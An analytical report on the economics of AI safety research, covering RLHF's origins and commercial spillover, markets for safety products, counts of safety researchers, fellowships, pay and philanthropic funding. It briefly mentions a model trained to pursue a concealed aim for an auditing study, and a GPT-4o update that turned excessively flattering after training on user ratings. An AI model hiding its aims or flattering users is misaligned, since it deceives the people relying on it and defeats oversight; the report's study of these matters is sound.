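The prediction has held up badly for research on model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. No customer had asked for this work. The sorting procedure identifies the work that would be first at risk if managers cared only about sales, but it does not predict everything a company will do.

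### How training from human feedback became a product

Training from human feedback began as an answer to the safety problem that people often can't write down exactly what they want a machine to do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A backflip is awkward to score with a formula, so a person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 of these choices, made in under an hour.

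Christiano explained years later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that he had worked on RLHF because he thought the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI would rely on human judgements of its behaviour. He still stood behind his work from 2017 to 2020, but he did not think all RLHF research was good for safety, and he objected to equating progress in RLHF with progress in alignment.

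OpenAI then applied the method to language, first to narrow tasks such as summarising and later to following instructions in general. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest model with feedback took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar process to make ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

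Customers noticed this safety work because it gave them what they asked for, but this also limits it, since people sometimes reward the wrong thing. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, but only after public embarrassment. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had made the model less honest by rewarding what users liked.

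### Whether capability spillover helps or harms safety

The dispute over RLHF is mostly about timing. One critic, commenting on Christiano's post, guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of research investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. If the critic is right, a small group of safety researchers greatly sped up commercial AI development.

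A faster industry leaves less time for safety work. Dung points out that if development went twice as fast, researchers could use each generation of AI systems for half as long before the next one replaced it. Some testing and control methods work only on systems below a certain level of capability, so they would also stop working sooner.

Christiano argued in his defence that RLHF mattered less to companies than critics supposed. He said that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could handle many obvious faults. He also argued that holding back methods like RLHF would leave people underestimating what AI systems could do, and that progress would be more abrupt when they found out. Another commenter on the post thought someone else would have tried RLHF or something equally good, since John Schulman's team, which the commenter credited with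 ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning.

The $10 billion estimate is fragile because it depends on crediting RLHF with nearly everything that followed ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also free, had a simple chat window, and used a better underlying model than the original GPT-3. The imitation argument also has a weakness, because Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred feedback-trained models to models that had only learned from examples. RLHF probably made the boom happen sooner, but nobody has a good measurement of how much sooner.

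Suppose the field has nine years before AI reaches some dangerous level, and makes one unit of safety progress a year. A new method adds two units but brings the danger forward by three years. The field then ends with eight units (six years of work plus two) instead of nine, so the method has done harm. If the resulting commercial boom also raised the field's yearly output by half, it would end with eleven. Whether such a method helps therefore depends on how much sooner it brings the danger, how much safety it adds, and whether the money it attracts reaches safety researchers.

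Spillover can do harm even without speeding anything up. A technique that makes a model obey its developer also makes it obey a censor or a criminal who controls it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, raises this danger but opposes stopping the research, partly because suicides involving badly aligned chatbots have already been reported. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical papers on alignment routinely assess whether a technique would help malicious users. It also proposes research into ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over what a model does. Such research would be harder to fund commercially, because paying customers want that control.

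### The case that markets reward safety

Anthropic's business rests on the hope that safety and sales support each other. The company argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, a premise critics dispute, and that it is therefore better to have careful companies at the frontier. Sales pay for research on the newest models and give the company influence over what rivals and governments do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between making models safe and making them appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability".

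Anthropic took the same message to investors in October 2026. The cover of its prospectus describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", and the prospectus lists AI safety expertise among the qualifications of the trustees who help choose its board. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, counted 11,900 customer accounts worth more than $100,000, so many of Anthropic's customers can afford to check what they are buying.

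But these customers may have come for the coding ability. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed a slowdown in Anthropic's growth that summer largely to the practical quality of its models compared with rivals'. A better test of the claim would be whether customers accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model because it is safer. Large buyers could supply that evidence by publishing how much weight they give safety when choosing a supplier.

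A reputation for safety can also lose a company business. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned of "political backlash" over its views (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Nolan reports that after Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the president announced that federal agencies must stop using them. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

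Some critics doubt that the market rewards the right safety work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at a research group that studies the social effects of AI, called Anthropic's marketing a "veneer of safety" in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She argued that the company had focused on distant catastrophes and neglected everyday errors and misuse. If she is right, the sorting procedure needs correcting, because a company could earn customers' trust by talking about risks they can't check. Ortutay (2026) similarly reports in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

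Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that commercial incentives favour safety. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it for important tasks. A business loses money if it puts an unreliable system in charge of something important, so poorly controlled AI will often be a bad purchase. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have fared badly.

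Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where the buyer suffers from a failure and can trace it to the product. They don't claim that markets are enough elsewhere. They describe earlier races to the bottom, such as those in steamboats and meatpacking, in which companies pushed the cost of accidents onto others until regulation made them pay. They disagree with people who fear catastrophe mainly about how quickly AI will spread and how powerful it will be. If AI spreads slowly, companies and regulators can learn from small accidents, but they would have no such chance with a system that could cause a catastrophe soon after release.

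### Firms that sell safety

Customer spending at specialist firms would show demand more directly than a frontier company's description of itself. Several such firms have raised substantial sums, mostly for products that protect the buyer.

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, sells interpretability. It announced a $50 million investment round in April 2025, which included Anthropic, and a $150 million round in February 2026. The Japanese internet company Rakuten has used Goodfire's methods to detect personal data passing through AI agents, and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, has worked with Goodfire to study what a model trained on DNA has learned. Basic interpretability research can evidently lead to products, but neither example required Goodfire to establish whether a model was hiding its aims.

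Irregular, which tests how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers pay for tests of their own models, which gives the tester a reason to avoid offending them. The nonprofit METR, which also evaluates frontier models, has declined payment from developers for that reason.

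Monitoring has attracted established security companies. In September 2025, F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI for $180 million and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. Both start-ups sold software that monitors the inputs and outputs of a company's AI systems to catch hidden instructions and leaks of confidential data.

Investment of this kind reflects investors' hopes, and neither it nor a purchase price shows how much a firm earns from customers. Finding out whether customers are paying for safety would require each firm's sales, divided among products that protect the buyer, tests that a law or contract requires, and research that mainly protects people other than the buyer. The last category is likely to be small.

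### What still needs another payer

Commercial demand is strong enough to support training from human feedback, protection against attacks on customers, and monitoring of agents for ordinary mistakes. These areas still have unsolved problems, but money from donors and governments would do more good where customers aren't already paying.

Defences against catastrophic misuse need outside pressure more than outside researchers, because the company holds the data and has to run the filter. A law can supply that pressure. Insurers are less likely to, since Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors won't supply it either if they consider only their own losses. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing had little on the risks to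 everyone else, which is to be expected in a document written for shareholders.

Basic interpretability, tests for concealed aims, multi-agent safety and safety by design have the weakest commercial support. Multi-agent safety is especially hard to fund commercially, because an accident between two companies' agents may not count as a failure of either company's product. Money for these categories has to come from a government, a philanthropist or a company willing to spend money it won't get back.

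A company that wants to do more safety research has to take the compute from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the example of a company that gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. To double the safety share, the company would have to cut the customers' share by a ninth or the capabilities share by a tenth. Cutting the customers' share would reduce sales without delaying new capabilities. Cutting the capabilities share would slow progress, which would give safety researchers more time but also give people longer to use, and possibly misuse, each generation of models. The paper cites Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for which demand has historically exceeded supply. A company in that position could have sold almost all the computing time it gives to safety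 research.

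## How many safety researchers there are and where they go

Outsiders' estimates of the number of safety researchers at OpenAI alone range from 15 to about 200, probably because outsiders define "safety researcher" differently. The same problem affects every figure for how fast the field is growing.

### Counting people organisation by organisation

The most detailed public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which its author posted on two forums where safety researchers discuss their work. He used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then went through their websites. He used each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications to make "an intuitive guess" at its number of full-time equivalents.

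He kept one list for technical research and another for policy, governance and advocacy. For 2025 he estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents, or 1,100 altogether. His earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, gave about 300 technical and 100 non-technical for 2022.

The rows of the 2025 technical list add up to 629 researchers. Removing the 25 at three groups that had closed or stopped technical research leaves 604, which the table sorts by employer.

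| Employer | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | 90 | 15% | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute 50 |
| University groups | 131 | 22% | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20 |
| Nonprofits, start-ups, training programmes and individuals | 332 | 55% | METR 31, Apart Research 30, Goodfire 29 |

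More than half of the organisations have five people or fewer, so the total depends heavily on a few large employers. One reader was surprised that the author's numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, and another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The author replied that he had based his numbers on the companies' research agendas and publications, and had included only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that his numbers might be too low, since the companies had grown quickly and many of their staff work on safety only some of the time.

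A later newspaper column, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), gave a much higher figure for the companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. She did not define a safety role, according to the summary. The term could cover alignment researchers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff.

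OpenAI is unlikely to have gone from 15 safety researchers to 200 in the six months between the two estimates, so most of the difference must come from how each one defines a safety researcher. Using Olson's figures in the 2025 list would raise the technical total from 604 to about 890, and the frontier companies' share of it from 15% to 42%.

The list has other problems. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an academic who works on technical safety objected that the list counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It leaves out academics who study safety without using the name, and he suggested that the author look through Chinese research institutes. The author agreed that he was using the number of people at these organisations as a stand-in for the number working on AI safety.

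The non-technical list probably includes too many people. It counts 25 full-time equivalents at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, but a member of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. It also includes 20 people at Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and 50 at the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI law. The work of these two organisations may reduce harm, but most of it isn't research.

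Each organisation is also counted under only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers appear under interpretability, although Anthropic also has teams for alignment and for defences against misuse. Even allowing for such rough categories, few people work on multi-agent safety (11 full-time equivalents) or provably safe AI (one). These areas are close to those that Delaney and Guest expected companies to neglect, and donors and universities had evidently not filled the gap by 2025.

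### Growth rates and what changes them

The estimate for technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing 26% a year. The estimate for all staff grew faster, by 40% a year (a factor of 2.75 overall), because the estimate for non-technical staff rose fivefold. The table compares these rates with two others calculated from the same lists in different ways.

| People included | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year |
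|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, two separate counts | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Technical and non-technical staff, two separate counts | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |
| Non-technical staff alone, two separate counts | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Technical staff, 2025 list applied to both years | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Technical staff, Olson's company figures in the later year only | 300 | 890 | 44% |

The 16% comes from adding up the staff on the 2025 list at organisations that already existed in 2022. It is too low because the calculation assumes that each of them had as many staff in 2022 as in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* makes the same assumption when it fits a curve to the years since 2010, which gives 21% for technical staff. In that curve, Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from the day it was founded. The 2022 post instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing,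 which gave 28%.

The 44% figure is too high because it uses a narrow definition at the start and a wide one at the end. Someone who reads the 2022 post and then a newspaper's figure for company safety staff could easily conclude that the field had nearly tripled.

The author's definition may have widened between his two counts. In 2022 he defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risks, such as human extinction. In 2025 he told a reader that the technical list covered a variety of risks, including misuse. Readers of the 2022 post also thought its non-technical count of nearly 100 people was too high, and one argued for about 55. Using 55 would raise the growth rate for all staff from 40% to about 46%.

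Another reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising because he kept finding people who had already been in the field for years. The reader calculated that the 2025 figure was also too low, and that the true number of technical staff was probably 50% to 100% higher, between 900 and 1,200. The growth rate is still 26% as long as the 2022 count was too low by the same proportion.

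Conference papers suggest that the field has grown. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025 at the conferences it examined, as safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.5% to 6.4%. A separate classification of papers at the three largest machine learning conferences, which used an AI model to read titles and abstracts, found 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025. Five of the nine safety papers at these conferences in 2019 had an established safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the recent growth has therefore come from people outside the organisations that a list like the 2025 one includes.

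Paper counts are an unreliable guide to the number of researchers, though, partly because teams have been getting larger. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that the average number of authors on an AI paper from industry rose from about 4.6 in 2021 to more than 8 in 2024. A doctoral student who writes one paper on making chatbots refuse harmful requests, then returns to computer vision, adds to the paper count but hardly at all to full-time equivalents. Researchers may also start to label the same work as safety research once safety becomes fashionable. The paper counts still make it likely that 26% understates the growth in research effort, but they can't support a precise alternative.

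### Counts for 2026 and for capabilities staff

No full count of the field exists for 2026. The companies could supply the most important part of one but have chosen not to. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked AI companies how many full-time equivalent technical staff their safety teams had. It told them to count each person once, under their main team, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave no numbers, though OpenAI described its teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named theirs. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+", all in a team that works on immediate product safety.

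Counting capabilities researchers is no easier. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said that more than 100,000 people worked on AI capabilities and only about 100 on technical safety. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* argues that the capabilities figure is far too high and that only people who push the most advanced systems forward should count. Todd's figure presumably includes many researchers who apply existing methods to new problems. A fair comparison using that figure would also count safety researchers broadly, including the academics missing from the 2025 list.

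Official statistics don't separate safety researchers from capabilities researchers. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that measures of the AI workforce often combine jobs that need very different skills, and sets out a way to identify the people who develop AI in the United States. That method would still put a safety researcher and a capabilities researcher in the same category if both build models.

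Safety's share of the companies' total staff understates its share of their technical staff, because the total includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. The four companies in Olson's count employed more than 11,000 people, and her 373 safety staff made up about 3.4% of them. If half of the 11,000 did no technical work, safety's share of technical staff would be about 6.8%. Safety's share of total staff can also fall while its share of research stays the same, because the companies are hiring many people to sell and install their products. The research group Epoch AI analysed the companies' job adverts and found that sales and related roles rose over a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

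It is unclear from the available headcounts whether safety's share of researchers is rising or falling. One reader of the 2025 count guessed that the capabilities field was growing by 30% to 40% a year, based on the growth of the leading companies' total staff and on the number of machine learning papers, which had roughly doubled every two years. If capabilities research grew by 35% a year and safety research by 26%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would have fallen by about 19% in three years. If safety research grew by 40% a year instead, the ratio would have risen by about 12%. The 26% rate is the fairer comparison because the 40% rate includes campaigners and regulators, but it probably misses much of the growth in universities.

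Safety's share of published AI papers has clearly risen. But frontier companies have good commercial reasons to keep new capabilities methods secret, so this does not show that safety's share of all AI research has risen.

### Newcomers and the jobs that stay empty

Many people now enter safety research through fellowships. These are paid programmes, often a few months long, in which a newcomer carries out a project with advice from an experienced researcher. One of the best known, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), supported several hundred people between 2021 and early 2026. According to an estimate made in spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people were likely to finish technical fellowships that year. Another 15 to 20 programmes train people for policy and governance and probably produce several hundred graduates a year.

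Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A programme with 50 places and a 3% acceptance rate receives about 1,670 applications. If two people each spend ten minutes on every application, the first reading takes about 560 hours between them. Reviewers with that workload will turn away some good candidates more or less at random. Some programmes also admit fewer people than they have room for.

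These numbers are hard to reconcile with the size of the field. If 80% of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows went on to work in safety, they would fill 1,600 to 2,000 jobs in a year, more than the whole field had in the 2025 count. Growth of 40% on a base of 1,100 would create only 440 jobs. Some people take two fellowships, some go back to a degree afterwards, and some probably take university or company safety jobs that the count missed. But the gap is so large that many fellows must also fail to find a full-time safety job soon after finishing.

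At the same time, employers say they cannot find the people they need. They most lack senior researchers who can work independently and supervise others, which limits how many juniors they can hire. If a field has 100 people who can each supervise four juniors, it can properly employ 400 juniors, however many apply. Hiring managers respond by choosing juniors who need very little supervision, which makes entry-level jobs even more competitive. AI systems that can do junior work strengthen this preference.

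Research managers are especially scarce, even though a good one need not be an outstanding researcher. Information security specialists are especially scarce too. Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on a leading safety job board called for security skills, yet few training programmes teach them. Governance organisations want people who understand both the technology and how government works, and some government posts are open only to citizens or to people with a security clearance. Growing nonprofits also struggle to find heads of operations, and those without one may have to postpone hiring researchers.

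Hiring practices account for some of the shortage. One organisation received 670 applications for one post, and one hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked qualified. Some employers would still rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. A senior professional described an eight-stage process that took eight months, for a job managing a small team. Experienced people from other industries also complained that interviewers tested their familiarity with the safety community more than their skills. These accounts come from a few dozen interviews, many with people who had not yet found work, so they may exaggerate the problem.

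Far more technical workers are outside the field than in it. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) describes access to technical talent as the bottleneck for safety work and looks for it in consulting firms, which employ about three million people. The paper samples machine learning consultancies around the world, estimates from LinkedIn profiles how many of their staff can do machine learning research, and then gives firms a trial task lasting several days. It compares the results with those of established AI companies and AI agents, which is a sensible check because listing machine learning on a profile does not prove that someone can do research. Consultants could relieve a shortage of engineers fairly quickly, but they would help less with the shortage of people who know which safety questions are worth studying.

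Training programmes have begun to target experienced people. In November 2026, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) added entries for a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, an intensive course for technical people moving into policy, and the Anthropic Residency, a research placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. It is too early to know whether graduates of these programmes will become the supervisors that employers lack.

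### Pay and the bidding for elite researchers

The best-known pay figures concern very few people. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, for Axios, that companies offered the most sought-after researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. A package of $200 million over four years would cover 200 safety researchers for the same period at a cost of $250,000 a year each. That is a third of the number of technical safety researchers counted in 2025.

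Such offers mostly go to people with a record of making models more capable, so they are a poor guide to the choice an ordinary safety researcher might face between a nonprofit and a frontier company. Nobody seems to have published a reliable comparison of what companies, nonprofits, universities and government agencies pay for similar safety work. Advertised salaries would be a start, but they understate pay at frontier companies, which also give staff shares that can multiply in value.

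Nonprofits can narrow the pay gap with companies when donors let them raise salaries. Universities and governments usually have less freedom to do this because their pay scales also apply to other staff. Pay gaps for senior researchers also affect students. If a company hires away a university's best-known safety researcher, the doctoral students she would have trained may go into another subject.

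Companies compete in other ways too. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was said to enforce agreements barring some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months. These agreements may protect Google's secrets, but they also make it harder for safety researchers to leave if the company's practices worry them. The same article suggested that Anthropic's commitment to safety had attracted some top engineers. If so, a reputation for safety helps a company recruit, as scientific freedom did in Stern's study. But those engineers may spend their time making Anthropic's models more capable.

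### Where people go next

To measure how many researchers leave universities for companies, one would choose a group of safety researchers from a given year's papers and record where they worked in each later year and whether they still worked on safety. One would do the same for capabilities researchers and for people moving from companies to universities. The results would need careful interpretation because some companies publish little, and a researcher who joins one and stops publishing could be doing safety research in private, working on products, or managing a team.

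Studies of co-authorship give only indirect evidence of where researchers go. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* found that teams on AI papers grew between 2021 and 2025, mainly because industry took part more and academics and company researchers wrote more papers together. This could happen if professors left for companies, if companies hired new graduates, or if professors stayed where they were and found company partners with more compute. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't follow individuals.

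Training programmes track individual participants. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants now work on AI safety and 10% have founded a safety organisation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, grew out of the programme. Combined data from several technical and governance programmes also put the share working on AI safety at around 80%, although the person who compiled the data warned that this figure may be unreliable.

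The true figure for fellowships as a whole could be lower, because MATS is unusually selective and people who have left the field may be less likely to answer a survey. The 80% also includes people who would have gone into safety without the programme, so it overstates what the training achieved. It does not measure how many graduates work at frontier companies, or how many of those do research that protects outsiders rather than work that makes a product more reliable.

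Safety researchers have also started companies that do capabilities research, Anthropic being the clearest case. When its founders left OpenAI, many people in the safety community supported them. Career advisers recommended engineers to the company, and wealthy allies invested in it. Critics argue that Anthropic has since moved from cautious internal research towards selling models to large customers, and that the community helped create another competitor in the race it feared. Some make the same argument about OpenAI and DeepMind, because concern about AI safety played a part in the founding of all three.

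That history matters more than the small number of people who moved would suggest. A safety researcher who takes a product job removes one person's work from the field, but one who founds a successful AI company may draw in thousands of engineers and billions of dollars, and make rivals speed up. Anthropic's defenders reply that the company also created many safety jobs. The 2025 list supports them on that point, since it counts 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic and readers suspected there were more. Whether those jobs make up for a faster race depends on how quickly the other companies would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

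### When a move to a company is a loss

A researcher who joins a company may continue the same research with better equipment. Jan Leike, who had led safety researchers at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Fortune. His move did not change the total number of safety researchers. Company researchers also help people elsewhere. Google DeepMind researchers helped write 107 safety papers at the three largest machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, but the company led just 42 of them.

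Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit produces one unit of safety research a year. A frontier company hires her, and access to its newest models lets her work 50% faster, but she spends a third of her time on urgent product problems, so she still produces one unit. If the nonprofit replaces her with someone from outside the field who produces 0.6 units, total safety research rises to 1.6 units. If the nonprofit can't find a replacement, the total stays at one. If the company later moves her to a product team, the total falls to 0.6 with a replacement and to zero without one.

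When a safety researcher moves to an AI company, the effect on safety research depends less on who employs her than on what she does after a year or two, whether her old employer can replace her, and how much her new work adds to the company's capabilities. If senior people are as scarce as employers say, a nonprofit that loses one may wait a long time for a replacement.

When safety researchers move to AI companies, some kinds of work suffer even if the total amount of safety work does not fall. An employee cannot independently evaluate her own employer, and she may need its permission to publish embarrassing findings. If METR or the AI Security Institute lost its most experienced testers to the companies they test, the companies might gain capable safety staff while the public lost a check on them. Some critics add that joining a company to make it safer works only if its leaders can be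 trusted to act on what safety staff find. But company researchers can learn about problems that outsiders would never see, so the field needs people in both places.

Moves from capabilities work into safety get less attention than moves out of safety. An engineer who spends five years making models more capable and then joins a safety nonprofit brings knowledge that few newcomers have, including how companies actually train their models. She is also the kind of senior recruit that safety employers say they lack. A count of departures from safety should be net of people like her. High pay for capabilities work may make her move easier, since someone who has already earned a lot can afford a lower salary.

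### What scarce researchers can demand

The scarcity that lets product teams outbid safety teams also gives researchers power over their employers, who would struggle to replace them. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who have used that power to push companies towards safety and regulation. An investor in OpenAI told her that the heads of AI companies must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

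Her clearest example is that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry, after some researchers had openly criticised the group. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition called "pacing the frontier".

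Researchers can also gain influence by leaving. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, partly because the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

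It is hard to tell how much the researchers achieved, because most of the evidence comes from employees, who may overestimate their influence, and from unnamed officials with their own interests. One source close to the US administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its policy positions follow from how quickly its technology is advancing. Political backlash and safety incidents were also pushing executives towards regulation, and some may have decided that regulation was coming anyway and they could do better by shaping it. If researchers' bargaining power were the main cause, companies that depend more on a few star scientists should have changed their positions sooner than companies under the same public pressure whose staff are easier to replace.

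Researchers' influence over their employers also has limits. OpenAI, for example, fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The researchers with the most leverage are often those who make models more capable, and they may not agree with their colleagues in safety. A capabilities researcher who threatens to leave over safety has more leverage than a safety researcher who does the same, because her departure would also reduce the company's revenue. The influence of safety staff therefore depends partly on how many of their better-paid colleagues share their worries.

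The concessions in Curi's account concern political donations, legislation and relations with the government. None of them gave safety teams more staff or compute. Researchers could ask for those too, and they could easily check from inside the company whether such a promise was kept. Their leverage depends on companies needing them, so it would weaken if AI systems learned to do their work.

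## What philanthropy pays for

Donors expect to put about $1.85 billion into AI safety in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. That total is the sum of the estimates in the November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin*, maintained by Manifund, an online platform for small grants. The total is rough because the estimates mix money already paid with targets and guesses.

### How to add up the grants

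The table gives the bulletin's figures for each funder and the basis of each 2026 figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Planned commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target, since removed from Longview's website |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit, covering all its causes |
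| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100M | A target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommended grants from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private information |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | Mostly projections from part of the year |
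| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

The table counts some money twice because funders give to one another. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, is sending about $2 million of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, so that sum appears under both Lightcone and the fund's successor. BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, gets part of its money from Coefficient Giving. But removing the overlaps visible in the bulletin would lower the 2026 total by less than $20 million, or about 1%.

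Adding recipients' announcements to funders' totals is a much bigger mistake. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research nonprofit's 2025 donors, so much of that $30 million is already in the table. A total should count either what the original donors give or what the final recipients get.

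Announcements also refer to different stages of giving. A pledge is a statement of intent, a commitment reserves money for a purpose or a recipient, and a payment transfers it. Euronews (2025) reported that the OpenAI Foundation had pledged $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI, without saying how fast it would spend the money. By late September 2026, the foundation had announced $815 million in specific commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, equal to less than 1% of the pledge.

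Multi-year grants can also distort annual totals. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Counting both grants in full when they were committed adds at least $138 million to the 2026 total, but the recipients will use about $58 million in the first year if they spend the money evenly.

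The safest approach is to count funding at one stage, usually commitments because most large funders report them, and to keep payments in a separate column. Published grant lists are a poor substitute for commitment or payment totals. On November 1, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed about $287 million in grants for 2026 from its two most relevant funds, but Coefficient says it committed more than that in August alone.

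### How fast the largest funder has grown

Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the organisations they join) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total.

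Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million for technical safety research alone in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The $1 billion expected in 2026 is about 22 times the 2024 figure, mostly because it uses a wider definition. The $409 million in the table is a third measure, the total of published grants from two funds, one of which has a remit wider than AI.

Even Coefficient found its growth hard to predict. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time setting up organisations that could use more money later. In August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. When a few very large grants make up much of the total, moving one by a month can change a year's growth rate considerably.

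Funding has grown much faster than the number of researchers. If technical safety staff kept growing by about 26% a year, Coefficient's commitments per researcher would have nearly quadrupled in two years. Researchers aren't four times better equipped, though, because some of the money is for later years, some pays for training, and new organisations need time to hire.

Company research spending may have grown faster still. If it rose in line with revenue from frontier models, which grew more than fivefold in a year according to Casper and colleagues, even Coefficient's giving grew more slowly. Research spending may have risen less than revenue, since companies also pay for the compute that customers use. Either way, Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 would have covered only one or two of the largest pay packages that companies offered star researchers that year.

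### What the largest grants buy

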